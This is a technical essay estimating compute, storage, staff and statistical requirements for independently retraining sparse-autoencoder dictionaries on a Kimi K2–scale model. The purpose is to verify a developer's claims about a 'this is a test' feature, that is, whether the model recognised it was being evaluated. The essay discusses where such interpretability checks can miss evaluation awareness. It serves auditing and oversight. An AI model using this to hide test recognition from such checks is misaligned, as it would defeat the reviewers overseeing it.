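Pretraining takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use. For Kimi K2:

6 × 32.6 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations

Dense training in case C takes 61 × 5.8 × 10²² ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, 16% more than pretraining Kimi K2. The 61 dictionaries would have 14.7 trillion parameters, 450 times as many as Kimi K2 uses on a token, but they would train on 40 billion tokens, and Kimi K2 trained on 388 times as many. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the ratio of the two totals is 450 / 388 ≈ 1.16.

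The result depends heavily on Kimi K2 using only a small fraction of its parameters on each token. If it used all 1.04 trillion, pretraining would take 32 times as much arithmetic, and case C would come to less than 4% of it. Separately, sparse kernels reduce case C to about a fifth of the model's actual pretraining arithmetic.

The comparison is less exact in GPU-hours, because models with many experts rarely reach 50% of peak. At 50%, pretraining would take 1.7 million H100-hours and cost $5.0 million. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that average utilisation in a series of small models fell from 35.7% with one expert to 22.0% with 32. At 22%, Kimi K2's pretraining would take 3.8 million H100-hours and cost about $11 million, twice as much as dense training in case C at 50%. None of these figures include post-training, failed runs or earlier research, so they are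 much lower than what Moonshot spent on the model.

Google's releases show how these cases compare in size with dictionaries that have already been trained. Lieberum and colleagues used more than 20% of GPT-3's training compute for their whole Gemma 2 release, which has over 400 dictionaries in its main set. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, so the release took at least 6 × 10²², roughly the same as dense training for the single dictionary in case B. Google DeepMind (2025) gives a total of more than 1 trillion trained parameters for the later Gemma 3 release, and case C would need about 14 times as many.

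### Why a full set of features costs so much more

When Anthropic announced its Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries in 2024, it called finding a full set of features "cost-prohibitive" because the computation needed with its approach at the time would "vastly exceed the compute used to train the model". Readers sometimes take this to mean that outsiders can't afford to retrain dictionaries at all.

Case C is about as expensive as pretraining, but it's still far from a full set. By Anthropic's frequency rule, reaching concepts that occur once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live features, roughly 64 times as many as in case B. If OpenAI's trend for tokens held at that width, the cost would be:

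- Tokens: 40 billion × 64^0.65 ≈ 0.6 trillion
- Operations at one layer: 12 × 1.07 billion × 7,168 × 0.6 trillion ≈ 5.5 × 10²⁵, or 18 times Kimi K2's pretraining
- Operations at 61 layers: 3.4 × 10²⁷, or about 1,100 times its pretraining

Even with the sixfold saving from sparse kernels, the total would be about 185 times pretraining, and higher if the number of tokens had to grow in proportion to width. A billion features is an arbitrary stopping point, since nobody knows how many features a model has. But Anthropic's statement holds under any of these assumptions.

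A reviewer checking one claim doesn't need a full set of features, because the claim concerns a particular concept, usually at a known layer. The reviewer can add text about that concept to the training data, making it common enough for a narrower dictionary to learn. Counting both collection and training, case A takes about 0.015% of the arithmetic used to pretrain Kimi K2. Case B takes 2% with dense training and 0.4% with ideal sparse kernels. Anthropic's statement is therefore a good reason to doubt any claim that rests on having found every feature, but it is weak evidence about whether a reviewer can afford to look for one.

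The cost of checking an absence claim is harder to estimate. If the claim covers the whole model ("nothing anywhere in the model was tracking the test"), reviewers must search every layer for a concept that may be rare, which raises the cost towards that of a full set of dictionaries.

### Trial runs, seeds and disk

The computing costs so far assume that everything works the first time. Papers often leave out the runs that didn't work. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports 1,000 to 1,200 H200-hours for the published experiments in a study of transcoders, excluding exploratory runs. In *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), the main experiments took about 32,000 GPU-hours, and preliminary tests of settings and designs added another 9,500, or 30%. Those experiments trained small language models, and a first attempt at a wide dictionary could easily waste more. It seems reasonable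 to add 30% for a team that has done this before and 100% for one that hasn't.

If the reviewer has kept the activations, a second seed adds only the cost of training. In case A, that is $440 per seed, so there's no good reason to skip it. In case B, each extra seed costs $94,000 with dense code or $16,000 with sparse kernels. Even Google has limited its use of extra seeds. Where a group of dictionaries in the Gemma 3 release has extra seeds, McDougall and colleagues trained them for only one combination of width and sparsity.

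Uncompressed activations at 2 bytes per number take up 43 TB in case A, 573 TB in case B and 35 PB in case C. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing them costs about $860, $11,500 and $700,000 a month. In case B, a month of storage therefore costs more than half as much as the $19,000 collection run. Storage was far cheaper than recomputing for Lieberum and colleagues, but they were presumably using Google's own disks. A reviewer who rents both storage and compute should compare quotes, and delete the activations as soon as the last seed has finished.

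In case C, it would be cheaper to run the model several times than to store everything at once. Ten passes, each saving about six layers, would take 63,500 GPU-hours and cost $187,000. The reviewer would need only 3.5 PB of disk at any one time.

### Labelling candidate features

Automated labelling is cheap on a small scale. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports evaluating four dictionaries five times each to measure how much benchmark scores vary between runs. The automated labelling and scoring cost about $30, or $1.50 per evaluation, though each evaluation presumably covered only a sample of the features.

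Good labels cost more than quick ones, because the usual checks miss labels that are too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covered every use of "stop" still scored high, because it correctly predicted when the feature was active. Finding the mistake requires testing the explanation on text where the feature should be inactive. Gao and colleagues call this extremely expensive when GPT-4 simulates the feature on each passage, and they instead used a much cheaper method based on short word patterns. The problem gets worse as dictionaries get wider, because their features get narrower.

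For a safety claim, this kind of mistake could decide the result, so the reviewer should budget for testing each serious candidate on plenty of text that resembles a test but isn't one.

The reviewer only needs to label the candidates, which are the features that are more active on test transcripts than on ordinary ones. Finding them takes very little computing. If thorough labelling costs $1 per feature (an assumption), labelling 500 candidates costs $500. Labelling all the features in case A would cost about $1 million, over 500 times as much as the GPU time. People also have to read the results. At ten minutes per feature, 500 candidates take 83 hours, or about two weeks of full-time work for one person.

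### Staff, and the low and high totals

Staff are the largest cost of a small replication. Someone has to modify the inference server, prepare the text, get the training code to run on several GPUs, interpret the features and write up the results. None of the published projects report their staff time. The paper on the GPT-4 dictionaries has nine authors and the one on the Gemma 2 release has ten, though they were also developing methods and probably didn't all work full-time on these projects.

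The next table assumes that a month of an engineer's time costs $25,000, including overheads. Case A takes 3 to 9 person-months, and case B takes 9 to 24. The other assumptions are:

- **Low:** H100s for collection, training at 50% of peak (with ideal sparse kernels in case B), one seed, 30% extra for trial runs, one month of storage and 500 candidate features.
- **High:** H200s for collection, dense training at 15% of peak, three seeds, 100% extra for trial runs, six months of storage and 5,000 candidate features.

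| | Case A, low | Case A, high | Case B, low | Case B, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | $1,400 | $3,300 | $19,000 | $44,000 |
| Training | $440 | $4,400 | $16,000 | $946,000 |
| Trial runs and failures | $560 | $7,700 | $10,000 | $990,000 |
| Disk | $900 | $5,200 | $11,000 | $69,000 |
| Labelling | $500 | $5,000 | $500 | $5,000 |
| Staff | $75,000 | $225,000 | $225,000 | $600,000 |
| **Total** | **$79,000** | **$250,000** | **$280,000** | **$2.7 million** |

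In case A, staff make up at least 90% of the total, so the total depends mostly on the number of person-months. Doubling chip prices would raise the low total by only about 3%. A team that already has working code could do the work for far less than $79,000, and one that had to learn from scratch might well spend more than $250,000. AI agents that write and debug much of the code could also lower the cost, though no one knows by how much.

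In case B, the efficiency of the training code affects the total cost most. One seed takes 5,300 GPU-hours with ideal sparse kernels at 50% of peak, and 107,000 with dense code at 15%, a twentyfold difference. Extra seeds and failed runs multiply that difference. Efficient sparse kernels would reduce the total from $2.7 million to about $860,000, even with every other assumption left at its high value. Three months of an engineer's time would cost $75,000, so a reviewer planning case B should pay for that work before renting a large cluster.

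Case C is far more expensive. The GPU time alone would cost about $1.3 million on the low assumptions and over $100 million on the high ones, more than any claim about a particular layer would justify.

### The next release and closed models

A dictionary describes the activations of one model, so much of this work has to be repeated when the developer releases another. According to *Kimi K2.5*, a page of technical notes on the model, its language model has the same shape as Kimi K2's, so the computing budget would stay the same. Starting from the K2 dictionaries might reduce it. McDougall and colleagues trained dictionaries for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models by starting from those for the pretrained versions. They report that training converged faster, but don't give the saving.

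The model card for *Kimi K3*, the next model in the series, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them in use on each token, with 93 layers and the same d of 7,168. If collection slows in proportion to the parameters in use, it would take 3.2 times as many GPU-hours. Training a dictionary of the same width at one layer would cost the same, because d hasn't changed. The cost of GPU time would rise from $1,900 to about $5,000 for case A, and from $113,000 to $154,000 for case B with dense training. The cost of dense training for every layer, as in case C, would rise by half to about $8.8 million. The reviewer could reuse most of the code, which in case A would save more than the entire cost of GPU time.

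A reviewer of a closed model doesn't know its shape in advance. If it had twice the d and ten times the active parameters of Kimi K2, case A would take 4,800 GPU-hours for collection and 300 for training, at a total cost of about $15,000. Case B would cost about $375,000 with dense training. The GPU time in case A would still cost less than a month of an engineer's salary.

The reviewer could get a reliable budget without learning the model's full design. The length of a single activation gives d, and a short timing test by the developer would give the collection speed. The number of layers matters only if the reviewer wants to cover all of them.

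## Comparing the retrained dictionary with the developer's

The developer's claim is about one feature in its own dictionary. The reviewer has to find that feature's counterpart among perhaps a million unnamed, unordered features in the new dictionary, or work out why there isn't one. Both are hard, because two dictionaries trained on the same data may share fewer than half of their features.

### Three tests for a match

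The simplest test compares the directions that two features add to the reconstruction:

c = (D · D′) / (‖D‖ ‖D′‖)

D is the decoder direction of the developer's feature and D′ that of the candidate. Their cosine, c, is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Researchers usually count 0.7 or more as a match. Chance alone would almost never produce that, since with d = 8,192 and a million random directions, the closest one to any given direction would have a cosine of only about 0.06. But real directions can share an offset that raises the cosines between them. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) grouped the activations of Pythia-160M, a small open model, into clusters. The average cosine between cluster centres was 0.36, and it fell to 0.002 when they subtracted the mean activation.

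The activation test runs both dictionaries on the same text and correlates the two features' values, f and f′, across tokens:

ρ = Σ (f − f̄)(f′ − f̄′) / √(Σ (f − f̄)² × Σ (f′ − f̄′)²)

Correlating the two features' values requires only the developer's values on an agreed text, so it works even if the developer won't release the feature's direction. The text has to contain the concept often, or the correlation will depend on only a few tokens. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* that features matched by direction in Pythia-70M had a median correlation of 0.90. The median for the second-closest direction was at most 0.03, so a direction match in that model usually meant a real counterpart.

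The effect test switches off each feature separately and compares how the model's output changes:

ε = Σ ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ ‖δ‖²

Here δ is the change from switching off the developer's feature and δ′ is the change from switching off the candidate. ε is 0 if the two effects are identical and 1 if the candidate has no effect. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, accepts a match if ε is at most 0.25, which means δ and δ′ differ by at most half the size of δ. In a language model, δ could be the change in next-token scores. For a claim about behaviour, the reviewer should also compare how often the model misbehaves.

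Li applied the effect test to dictionaries for two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, pairing features across seeds by direction. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and width. In the worst case, 512 pairs had cosines above 0.7 for both their encoder and decoder directions, but 208 of these failed. The percentages may differ for language models, but the failures show that similar directions don't guarantee similar effects.

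Running the effect test on thousands of candidates takes a lot of computing. Li found a cheaper approximation that uses only the layer where the dictionary sits:

ε at the layer = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

The ratio r compares the candidate's overall strength on the text with that of the developer's feature. Here ρ is computed without subtracting the averages, which makes little difference for rarely active features. The approximate formula wrongly predicted the result of the full effect test for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. The disagreement persisted on new images for one pair, with an error of 0.18 at the layer and 0.45 at the output. A reviewer can screen candidates with the formula, then run the full test on the few features the claim depends on.

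For the newest models, the developer may have published a contrastive vector but no dictionary feature. The same tests work with the vector in place of D and the activation's component along that vector in place of f.

### A case where the tests disagree

Suppose the developer's feature "this is a test" has a value of 2 on 100 tokens of a 10,000-token text and 0 on the rest. The reviewer's best candidate points in nearly the same direction, with c = 0.96. It also has a value of 2, but only on 25 of those tokens, all from coding tests.

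- **Direction:** 0.96, a clear match.
- **Activation:** ρ = 0.50, which is ambiguous.
- **Effect at the layer:** r = 0.5, so ε = 1 + 0.25 − 2 × 0.5 × 0.96 × 0.5 = 0.77, a clear failure.

If the rest of the model responds roughly in proportion, switching off the candidate has about a quarter of the effect the developer reported. The reviewer might wrongly conclude that the developer exaggerated, when the new dictionary may have split the concept across several features. Suppose it has three more features with similar directions, which cover the other 75 tokens. Taken together, the four features have r = 1 and ρ = 1, so ε falls to 2 − 2 × 0.96 = 0.08.

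The activation test can also produce a false match. If every test transcript in the shared text is formal, a formality feature might reach ρ = 0.95 with the developer's test feature while pointing in a very different direction, say c = 0.1. With equal strengths, ε is 1.81, worse than if the feature had no effect. Adding formal text that isn't a test to the shared text would expose the mismatch without intervening on the model.

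### How far two seeds agree

The reviewer needs to know how often features go missing when only the random seed changes before blaming the developer for a missing feature. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed that set the starting values. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder and matching by decoder both paired it with the same feature in the other dictionary, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two dictionaries for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. Among nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

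Several later studies found more agreement. For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, enough to estimate how often each feature reappears. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but few features were near that average. Roughly half reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and a tenth in at most 5%. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) argues that high consistency is achievable and reports an average cosine similarity of 0.80 between matched features.

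The lowest reported figures, between 1.1% and 3.9%, come from *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), which counted only pairs of features that were each other's closest match. The highest, 93.3%, comes from *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), for a dictionary with only 15 features.

| Source | Model | Features | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131k | 30% shared |
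| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32k | 42% shared |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16k | 52% in nearly every run, 10% in almost none |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 65k | 48% in nearly every run, 2% in almost none |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | 8k | 64% in all three seeds at k = 64, 56% at k = 128, 3% at k = 256 |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16k | average cosine 0.80 |
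| *How Pruning Reshapes Features* | Gemma 3 and others | 8 × d | 1.1–3.9% mutual closest matches |
| *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* | ORZ-7B | 15 | 93.3% matched |

The figures vary partly because the studies define agreement differently and partly because the dictionaries themselves differ. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement fell as they added features or raised k, and rose with longer training. The 3% in Lim and colleagues' results is an extreme case, since only about a fifth of that dictionary's features were active often enough to count as live. The effect of width is less consistent. Going from 16k to 65k features reduced the share of stable features from 56% to 48% at the Gemma layer in the table, but raised it from 34% to 39% at one layer of GPT-2.

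None of these dictionaries has a million features, and none of the models is close to the frontier, so any figure for the agreement to expect in a real dispute is a guess. The reviewer can measure it by training two dictionaries that differ only in their random seed. If those two share 40% of their features with each other and 38% with the developer's dictionary, the developer's differs from them about as much as another seed would. If they share only 10% with the developer's, something else probably differs, such as the training text, the sparsity, the layer or the snapshot of the model.

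Rare features match least closely across seeds, which is a problem for safety claims. Song and colleagues grouped matched features by how often they were active and found an average cosine similarity of 0.51 for features active fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens, and 0.96 for those active more than 26,700 times. Adding text about a concept may therefore also make its feature more likely to recur with another seed.

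Features that don't recur also tend to matter less. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that switching off unstable features did less damage to the model's predictions than switching off a quarter as many stable ones. Automatic labels for unstable features often described spelling, and 39% of them contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable features. But some features that don't recur have convincing labels. Paulo and Belrose found one that was active on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations and had no real counterpart in the dictionary trained from the other seed.

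A good label is weak evidence that a feature is real. In a control experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Many features still got high scores for their labels, but hardly any recurred when dictionaries were trained with different random seeds.

Without training anything, the reviewer can get some idea of whether the developer's feature would recur in a retrained dictionary. Lim and colleagues predicted features' stability from six measurements on a single dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable feature, their method ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time. The best single predictor was how closely a feature's ten nearest neighbours pointed in its direction, and to the researchers' surprise, features with closer neighbours recurred more often. The method still scored 77% when fitted to Pythia-70M and tested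 on GPT-2, but its reliability on a frontier model is unknown.

Reconstruction error is a poor guide to when a dictionary's directions have become reproducible. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained dictionaries on a small model that does modular arithmetic. The error stopped falling by the 20th pass through the data, while agreement between dictionaries trained from different random seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 passes. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports cases where the error appeared to have converged but the directions agreed barely more than random ones would. A reviewer can train two dictionaries from different seeds side by side and continue until their agreement stops rising.

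Google's Gemma 3 release should make it possible to study these questions on larger models. McDougall and colleagues trained dictionaries from extra seeds at four depths of all five models. Anyone can use them to measure how agreement between seeds changes with model size, with depth, and between the residual stream and the outputs of individual components. The release also includes extra seeds for transcoders and for dictionaries that span several layers. Each group of seeds covers only one width and sparsity, so reviewers can't use them to measure how agreement changes with either. The release's evaluations cover reconstruction and interpretability but not agreement between seeds. The earlier Gemma 2 release is unsuitable because every dictionary in it started from the same seed, as Google's team told Paulo and Belrose.

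### Designs meant to agree more often

The older penalty on the size of the scores seems to make dictionaries more reproducible than keeping the k largest scores. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81% of features were stable with the penalty and 52% without it, at similar sparsity. The penalty also made the reconstruction worse, with 83% of the variance explained compared with 89%. Song and colleagues found the opposite ranking on Pythia-160M. Brzozowski and Chung mention differing numbers of dead features as a possible cause of this conflict, but don't settle it.

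*Archetypal SAE* (2025) proposes building every feature from a fixed set of typical activations, and reports much higher agreement between runs on image models. Brzozowski and Chung found that the runs had started from identical decoders, so they agreed before any training. They also found that when runs on Pythia-160M started from different points, the archetypal dictionaries converged more slowly than ordinary ones. The same objection applies to a reviewer who starts training from the developer's dictionary, because any agreement afterwards may be left over from the start.

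Pooling several seeds looks more promising. Gerasimov and colleagues merged near-duplicate features from independent runs, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often, and trained the resulting dictionary for another 2 million tokens. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary dictionary and had far fewer unstable features. The serious drawback for a reviewer is that rare features recur least, so pooling may discard the feature in dispute. Searching each seed separately makes more sense.

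### Split and absorbed features

Even with unlimited seeds, there may be no single correct set of features to find. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether dictionaries converge on a unique and complete list of indivisible features. They trained eight dictionaries for GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features, and moved features from wider dictionaries into narrower ones ("stitching"). Some of these features lowered the narrower dictionary's error by adding information it had lacked, while others raised the error by duplicating information it already had. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest.

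Wider dictionaries also contained features that combined simpler ones. Leask and colleagues found this by training a second, small autoencoder on the directions of a 49,152-feature dictionary. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, words that start with a capital E and a few other things. They conclude that no single width gives the true list of features, and recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task. A reviewer with a narrower dictionary than the developer's might therefore find only the parts of a feature in the developer's dictionary.

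Absorption is harder to notice. *A is for Absorption* (2024) studied features that seem to track a word's first letter. Such a feature might be active on most words that start with L but not on "lion", because a feature for lions activates instead. None of the Gemma 2 dictionaries it tested identified first letters as well as a simple classifier trained directly on the activations. In the same way, a general test feature could fail to activate on a familiar coding benchmark that has its own feature.

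To check for splitting, the reviewer can train a small classifier on only the best one, two or five features and measure how well it recognises the concept. *Tree SAE* (2026), following a rule from the first-letter study, counts a concept as split if adding a feature raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. F1 combines the share of cases the classifier finds with the share of its detections that are correct. If one feature scores 0.55 on test transcripts and four together score 0.90, the reviewer should treat the four as a group.

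But most of the failures in the vision models Li tested weren't simple cases of one feature splitting into a few. In the setting where 1,790 single features had passed the effect test, 1,795 passed when Li replaced each feature with a group of up to eight from the other seed. Using a weighted combination of all the other dictionary's features raised the number to only 1,852.

### When no feature matches

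There are four main reasons why a reviewer might find no counterpart. The new dictionary may be too small or undertrained, its text may have lacked the concept, the concept may be split across several features, or the developer's claim may be wrong. Three checks together can usually tell these apart:

| Reason | Equally rare control concepts | Error after adding the developer's feature | Small group of features |
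|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary too small or undertrained | mostly missing | falls | recognises the concept poorly |
| Text lacked the concept | mostly found | falls | recognises it poorly |
| Concept split or absorbed | mostly found | rises | recognises it well |
| Claim wrong | mostly found | rises | recognises it poorly |

Control concepts are ones that the dictionary should contain if it is good enough for the claim. The reviewer counts how often candidate concepts occur in the training text, then picks perhaps 40 that the model clearly represents and that are about as common as the reviewer believes the disputed concept to be. The reviewer should fix this list before looking at any results, and should search for the control features using the same procedure as for the test feature.

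Suppose the dictionary has features for 36 of the 40. If the model represented tests in a similar way, the reviewer would have about a 10% chance of missing the feature. If the reviewer started at even odds, not finding it would raise the probability that the model has no such representation to 1 / (1 + 0.1) = 91%. If the dictionary had only 20 of the 40, the probability would rise to only 67%.

The controls have to resemble the concept in more than frequency. Anthropic's frequency counts used single words, but better controls for test awareness would be concepts a model has to infer from context, such as "this answer will get a grade", "this text is a translation" or "the speaker is joking". A dictionary could have a feature for every chemical element and still have none for these concepts.

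Adding the developer's feature to the new dictionary is Leask and colleagues' stitching, applied to a single feature. If e is the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to rebuild, and v is the developer's feature value times its direction, the squared error changes by:

‖v‖² − 2 v · e

If the dictionary misses the feature's contribution completely, e contains all of v and the squared error falls by ‖v‖². If other features already supply it, e contains none of v and the squared error rises by the same amount. The squared error doesn't change when e contains half of v, so a result near zero is inconclusive.

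A reviewer who doesn't have the developer's direction for a concept can compare the reconstruction error on text with and without the concept. Leask and colleagues' 1,536-feature dictionary had a feature for the phrase "make sure", and their 768-feature dictionary didn't. On text where that feature was active, the error rose by 13% in the larger dictionary and by 22% in the smaller one. Part of the rise came from the text being harder to reconstruct, so the reviewer needs a second dictionary or a set of control texts for comparison.

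Spliced loss, the rise in the model's prediction error when it runs on the reconstructions, works the same way, but its average over ordinary text barely changes when a rare feature is missing. If losing a feature raised the loss by 1 on one token in a million, the average would rise by 0.000001. The reviewer should measure it only on passages that contain the concept. It would also be worth letting the model continue test transcripts while it runs on the reconstructions. If the continuations express suspicion as often as they do without the reconstructions, the information has probably survived somewhere in the dictionary.

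If labelling a sample of the text shows that the concept is much rarer than the controls, the reviewer should add text that contains the concept and train again. If the controls are also missing from the retrained dictionary, agreement between seeds helps show whether the dictionary is undertrained or too small. It suggests that the dictionary needs more training if it is still rising, or more features if it has levelled off.

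The last row of the table matters most to the developer, so the reviewer should rule out mundane causes before relying on it. The two sides may have used different snapshots or layers, or low-precision training may have damaged the dictionary on special tokens. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared separately trained copies of a small model and found that at least 98% of dictionary features matched with a cosine above 0.5, but predictions about what individual components do failed to carry over between copies. Two snapshots from one training run should be much more alike, but a loose match in direction is still weak evidence that the features have the same effects.

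### How many seeds each claim needs

If a feature reappears in a share p of runs, the chance of finding it at least once in s seeds is 1 − (1 − p)^s:

| Reappearance rate | 1 seed | 3 seeds | 5 seeds | 10 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 98% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 30% | 30% | 66% | 83% | 97% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% |

Two or three seeds are probably enough to support a claim that a feature is present. If a second seed also produces the feature, it is unlikely to be an accident of training. More seeds add little, because most features in Gerasimov and colleagues' results recurred either nearly always or almost never.

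A claim about a feature's or group's effect needs at least three seeds in which it appears, to show how much the effect varies. Li sampled 640 features in each setting and tested each one's counterparts in four other seeds. Only 8% to 58% passed the effect test in all four. The reviewer should report the effect in every seed, along with the effect of switching off unrelated features of similar strength. If suppressing the test feature doubles misbehaviour in one seed and changes nothing in two others, the average would hide the disagreement between seeds.

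Checking a claim that no feature for recognising a test was active on the disputed transcripts requires retraining with five or more seeds, and even those can't fully confirm it. One well-validated feature of this kind that was active on those transcripts is enough to refute the claim. To confirm it, the reviewer first has to find features that become active when the model recognises a test, then show that they were inactive on the disputed transcripts. A dictionary with no such features can't provide that evidence.

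A lack of feature activation is only as informative as the features are reliable. A group of features that detects 90% of the tests in a held-out set still misses one in ten, and the misses may cluster. Obvious tests are the easiest to collect and detect, while an absence claim usually concerns a realistic scenario that gives few clues. The features might fail to activate on twenty transcripts from one such scenario for the same reason, so those transcripts are much weaker evidence than twenty independent results.

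Extra seeds reduce only the part of this uncertainty that comes from the starting values. If a feature is missing from five runs with different seeds, its reappearance rate could still be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level, and after ten runs as high as 26%. Extra runs cost little at a million features, but they all share the same text, width and layer, so a concept too rare in the text will probably be missing from all of them. To support a claim that a feature is absent, it is therefore better to vary the text and width between runs than to repeat the same recipe ten times.

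## Smaller retrainings that still test the claim

Training a dictionary with 16 million features at one layer of a model shaped like Kimi K2 costs about $113,000 in GPU time with dense code. Reviewers can test many claims for much less if they choose the text carefully, nest the features, reuse an existing dictionary or practise on another model. The table gives the GPU cost of six smaller versions, assuming the same prices and training speed as the full run.

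| Version | What the reviewer trains | GPU cost | Share of full run | Claims it can test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow dictionary | 131,072 features on 300 million tokens chosen around the claim, each used five times | $170 | 0.2% | presence; effect on similar text |
| Nested dictionary | 1 million features, ordered from broad to fine, on 3 billion tokens | $2,100 | 2% | presence and effect; can refute absence |
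| Pilot series | five dictionaries of 16,384 to 262,144 features on 500 million tokens, each used three times | $340 | 0.3% | presence, if the concept turns up |
| Warm start | 16 million features, starting from a finished dictionary, on 250 million tokens | $710 | 0.6% | effect; presence in a new snapshot |
| Short fine-tuning | an existing dictionary, on 25 million tokens | $50–$940 | under 1% | effect |
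| Stand-in model | 131,072 features for an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 1.7 billion tokens | $210 | 0.2% | none about the target model |

Staff, disk space and failed runs are extra.

### Text chosen around the claim

A dictionary trained on general text uses most of its features for common patterns. If it is trained only on text about one subject, the same number of features can cover that subject in more detail.

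O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained dictionaries on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. The dictionaries had 16,384 to 1 million features and were trained on one layer of each of two Gemma 2 models. On medical text, they explained 15–20% more variance than Google's general dictionaries for the same models. Their features were also more specific. One tracked infectious mononucleosis, while a typical feature from a general dictionary tracked the word "often" in medical sentences. Some advantage was to be expected, because Google's dictionaries also had to cover every other subject. If the trend from Llama-3.1 8B holds here, 50 million activations are enough for only about 20,000 to 40,000 features, so the widest medical dictionaries were probably undertrained, and a reviewer with little text would do better with a small one.

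The choice of text can matter even more for a single safety concept. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compares how well two equally wide dictionaries, each trained on 400 million tokens, reconstruct the refusal direction. One feature from the dictionary trained on conversations did about as well as 32 features from the one trained on web text. A dictionary trained on only 100 million tokens of users' instructions also reconstructed the direction better than the web-text one. Each dataset had only one dictionary, so the random seed may explain part of the gap.

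The closest evidence on effect claims is an experiment in *Decoding Dark Matter* with a small classifier that predicted whether a biography described a professor or a nurse. Every professor in its training data was male and every nurse female, so it had learned to rely on gender. The researchers switched off features linked to gender and measured accuracy on a balanced set of biographies. With general dictionaries, accuracy for the group it classified least accurately rose from 24% to 76%. After they fine-tuned the same dictionaries on 8 million tokens of similar text, found using five example biographies, it rose to 88.5%. However, they used labels from balanced data to help pick the features, and a reviewer of a safety claim may have nothing equivalent.

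The same paper tests a training loss that gives more weight to badly reconstructed activations:

L = (1/t) ln((1/N) Σ e^(t Lᵢ))

Lᵢ is the ordinary loss on one of N activations, and a larger t gives more weight to the activations with the highest loss. For losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the ordinary average is 2, while the new loss is 3.7 with t = 1 and 4.9 with t = 10. Dictionaries trained this way covered more rare words, and their features' labels predicted the features' activity better. However, the features were broader, which allows less precise control, and training was slower and less stable. The method therefore seems better suited to searching for a concept than to measuring its effect.

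A feature learned from narrow text may not work elsewhere. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* examined features that indicate whether a question can be answered and found that they transferred inconsistently to other kinds of questions, so it is especially important to check the feature on held-out test suites and genuine sessions. If no feature appears, the result is more informative than it would be with web text, because the concept was common in the training text. But the result applies only to situations like those in that text.

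### Features nested from broad to fine

Ordinary training encourages absorption because absorption reduces the number of active features. On a task from a well-known coding benchmark, for example, the dictionary can use one fewer feature if the direction of the benchmark's own feature includes "this is a test" and the general test feature stays off.

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, reduced this problem by nesting small dictionaries inside larger ones, like Russian dolls. In their main experiment, the first 2,048 features had to reconstruct the activation on their own. So did the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and finally all 65,536. The loss adds up the error at every size:

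L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features. The smallest dictionary has no room for a feature specific to one benchmark, so its general test feature has to be active on benchmark tasks too. Later features can then add the details.

These dictionaries were trained on 500 million tokens from Gemma 2 2B and tested on features for a word's first letter. Each dictionary in the table has about 40 active features per token.

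| | Ordinary | Nested |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Training with nesting took about 50% longer. Training five separate dictionaries of the same sizes would take about 80% more arithmetic than training the largest alone, so nesting is a fairly efficient way to get several widths. Switching off the features for one concept also disturbed other concepts less than in ordinary dictionaries, which helps with testing claims about what features do.

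Nesting could help most with absence claims, because a general feature with fewer gaps is more likely to activate on a real test. But nesting protects a feature only from absorption by features in later groups. A rare concept may first appear in the last group, where its neighbours can still absorb it. Adding text about the concept should make it more likely to appear in an earlier group, so it makes sense to combine nesting with chosen text.

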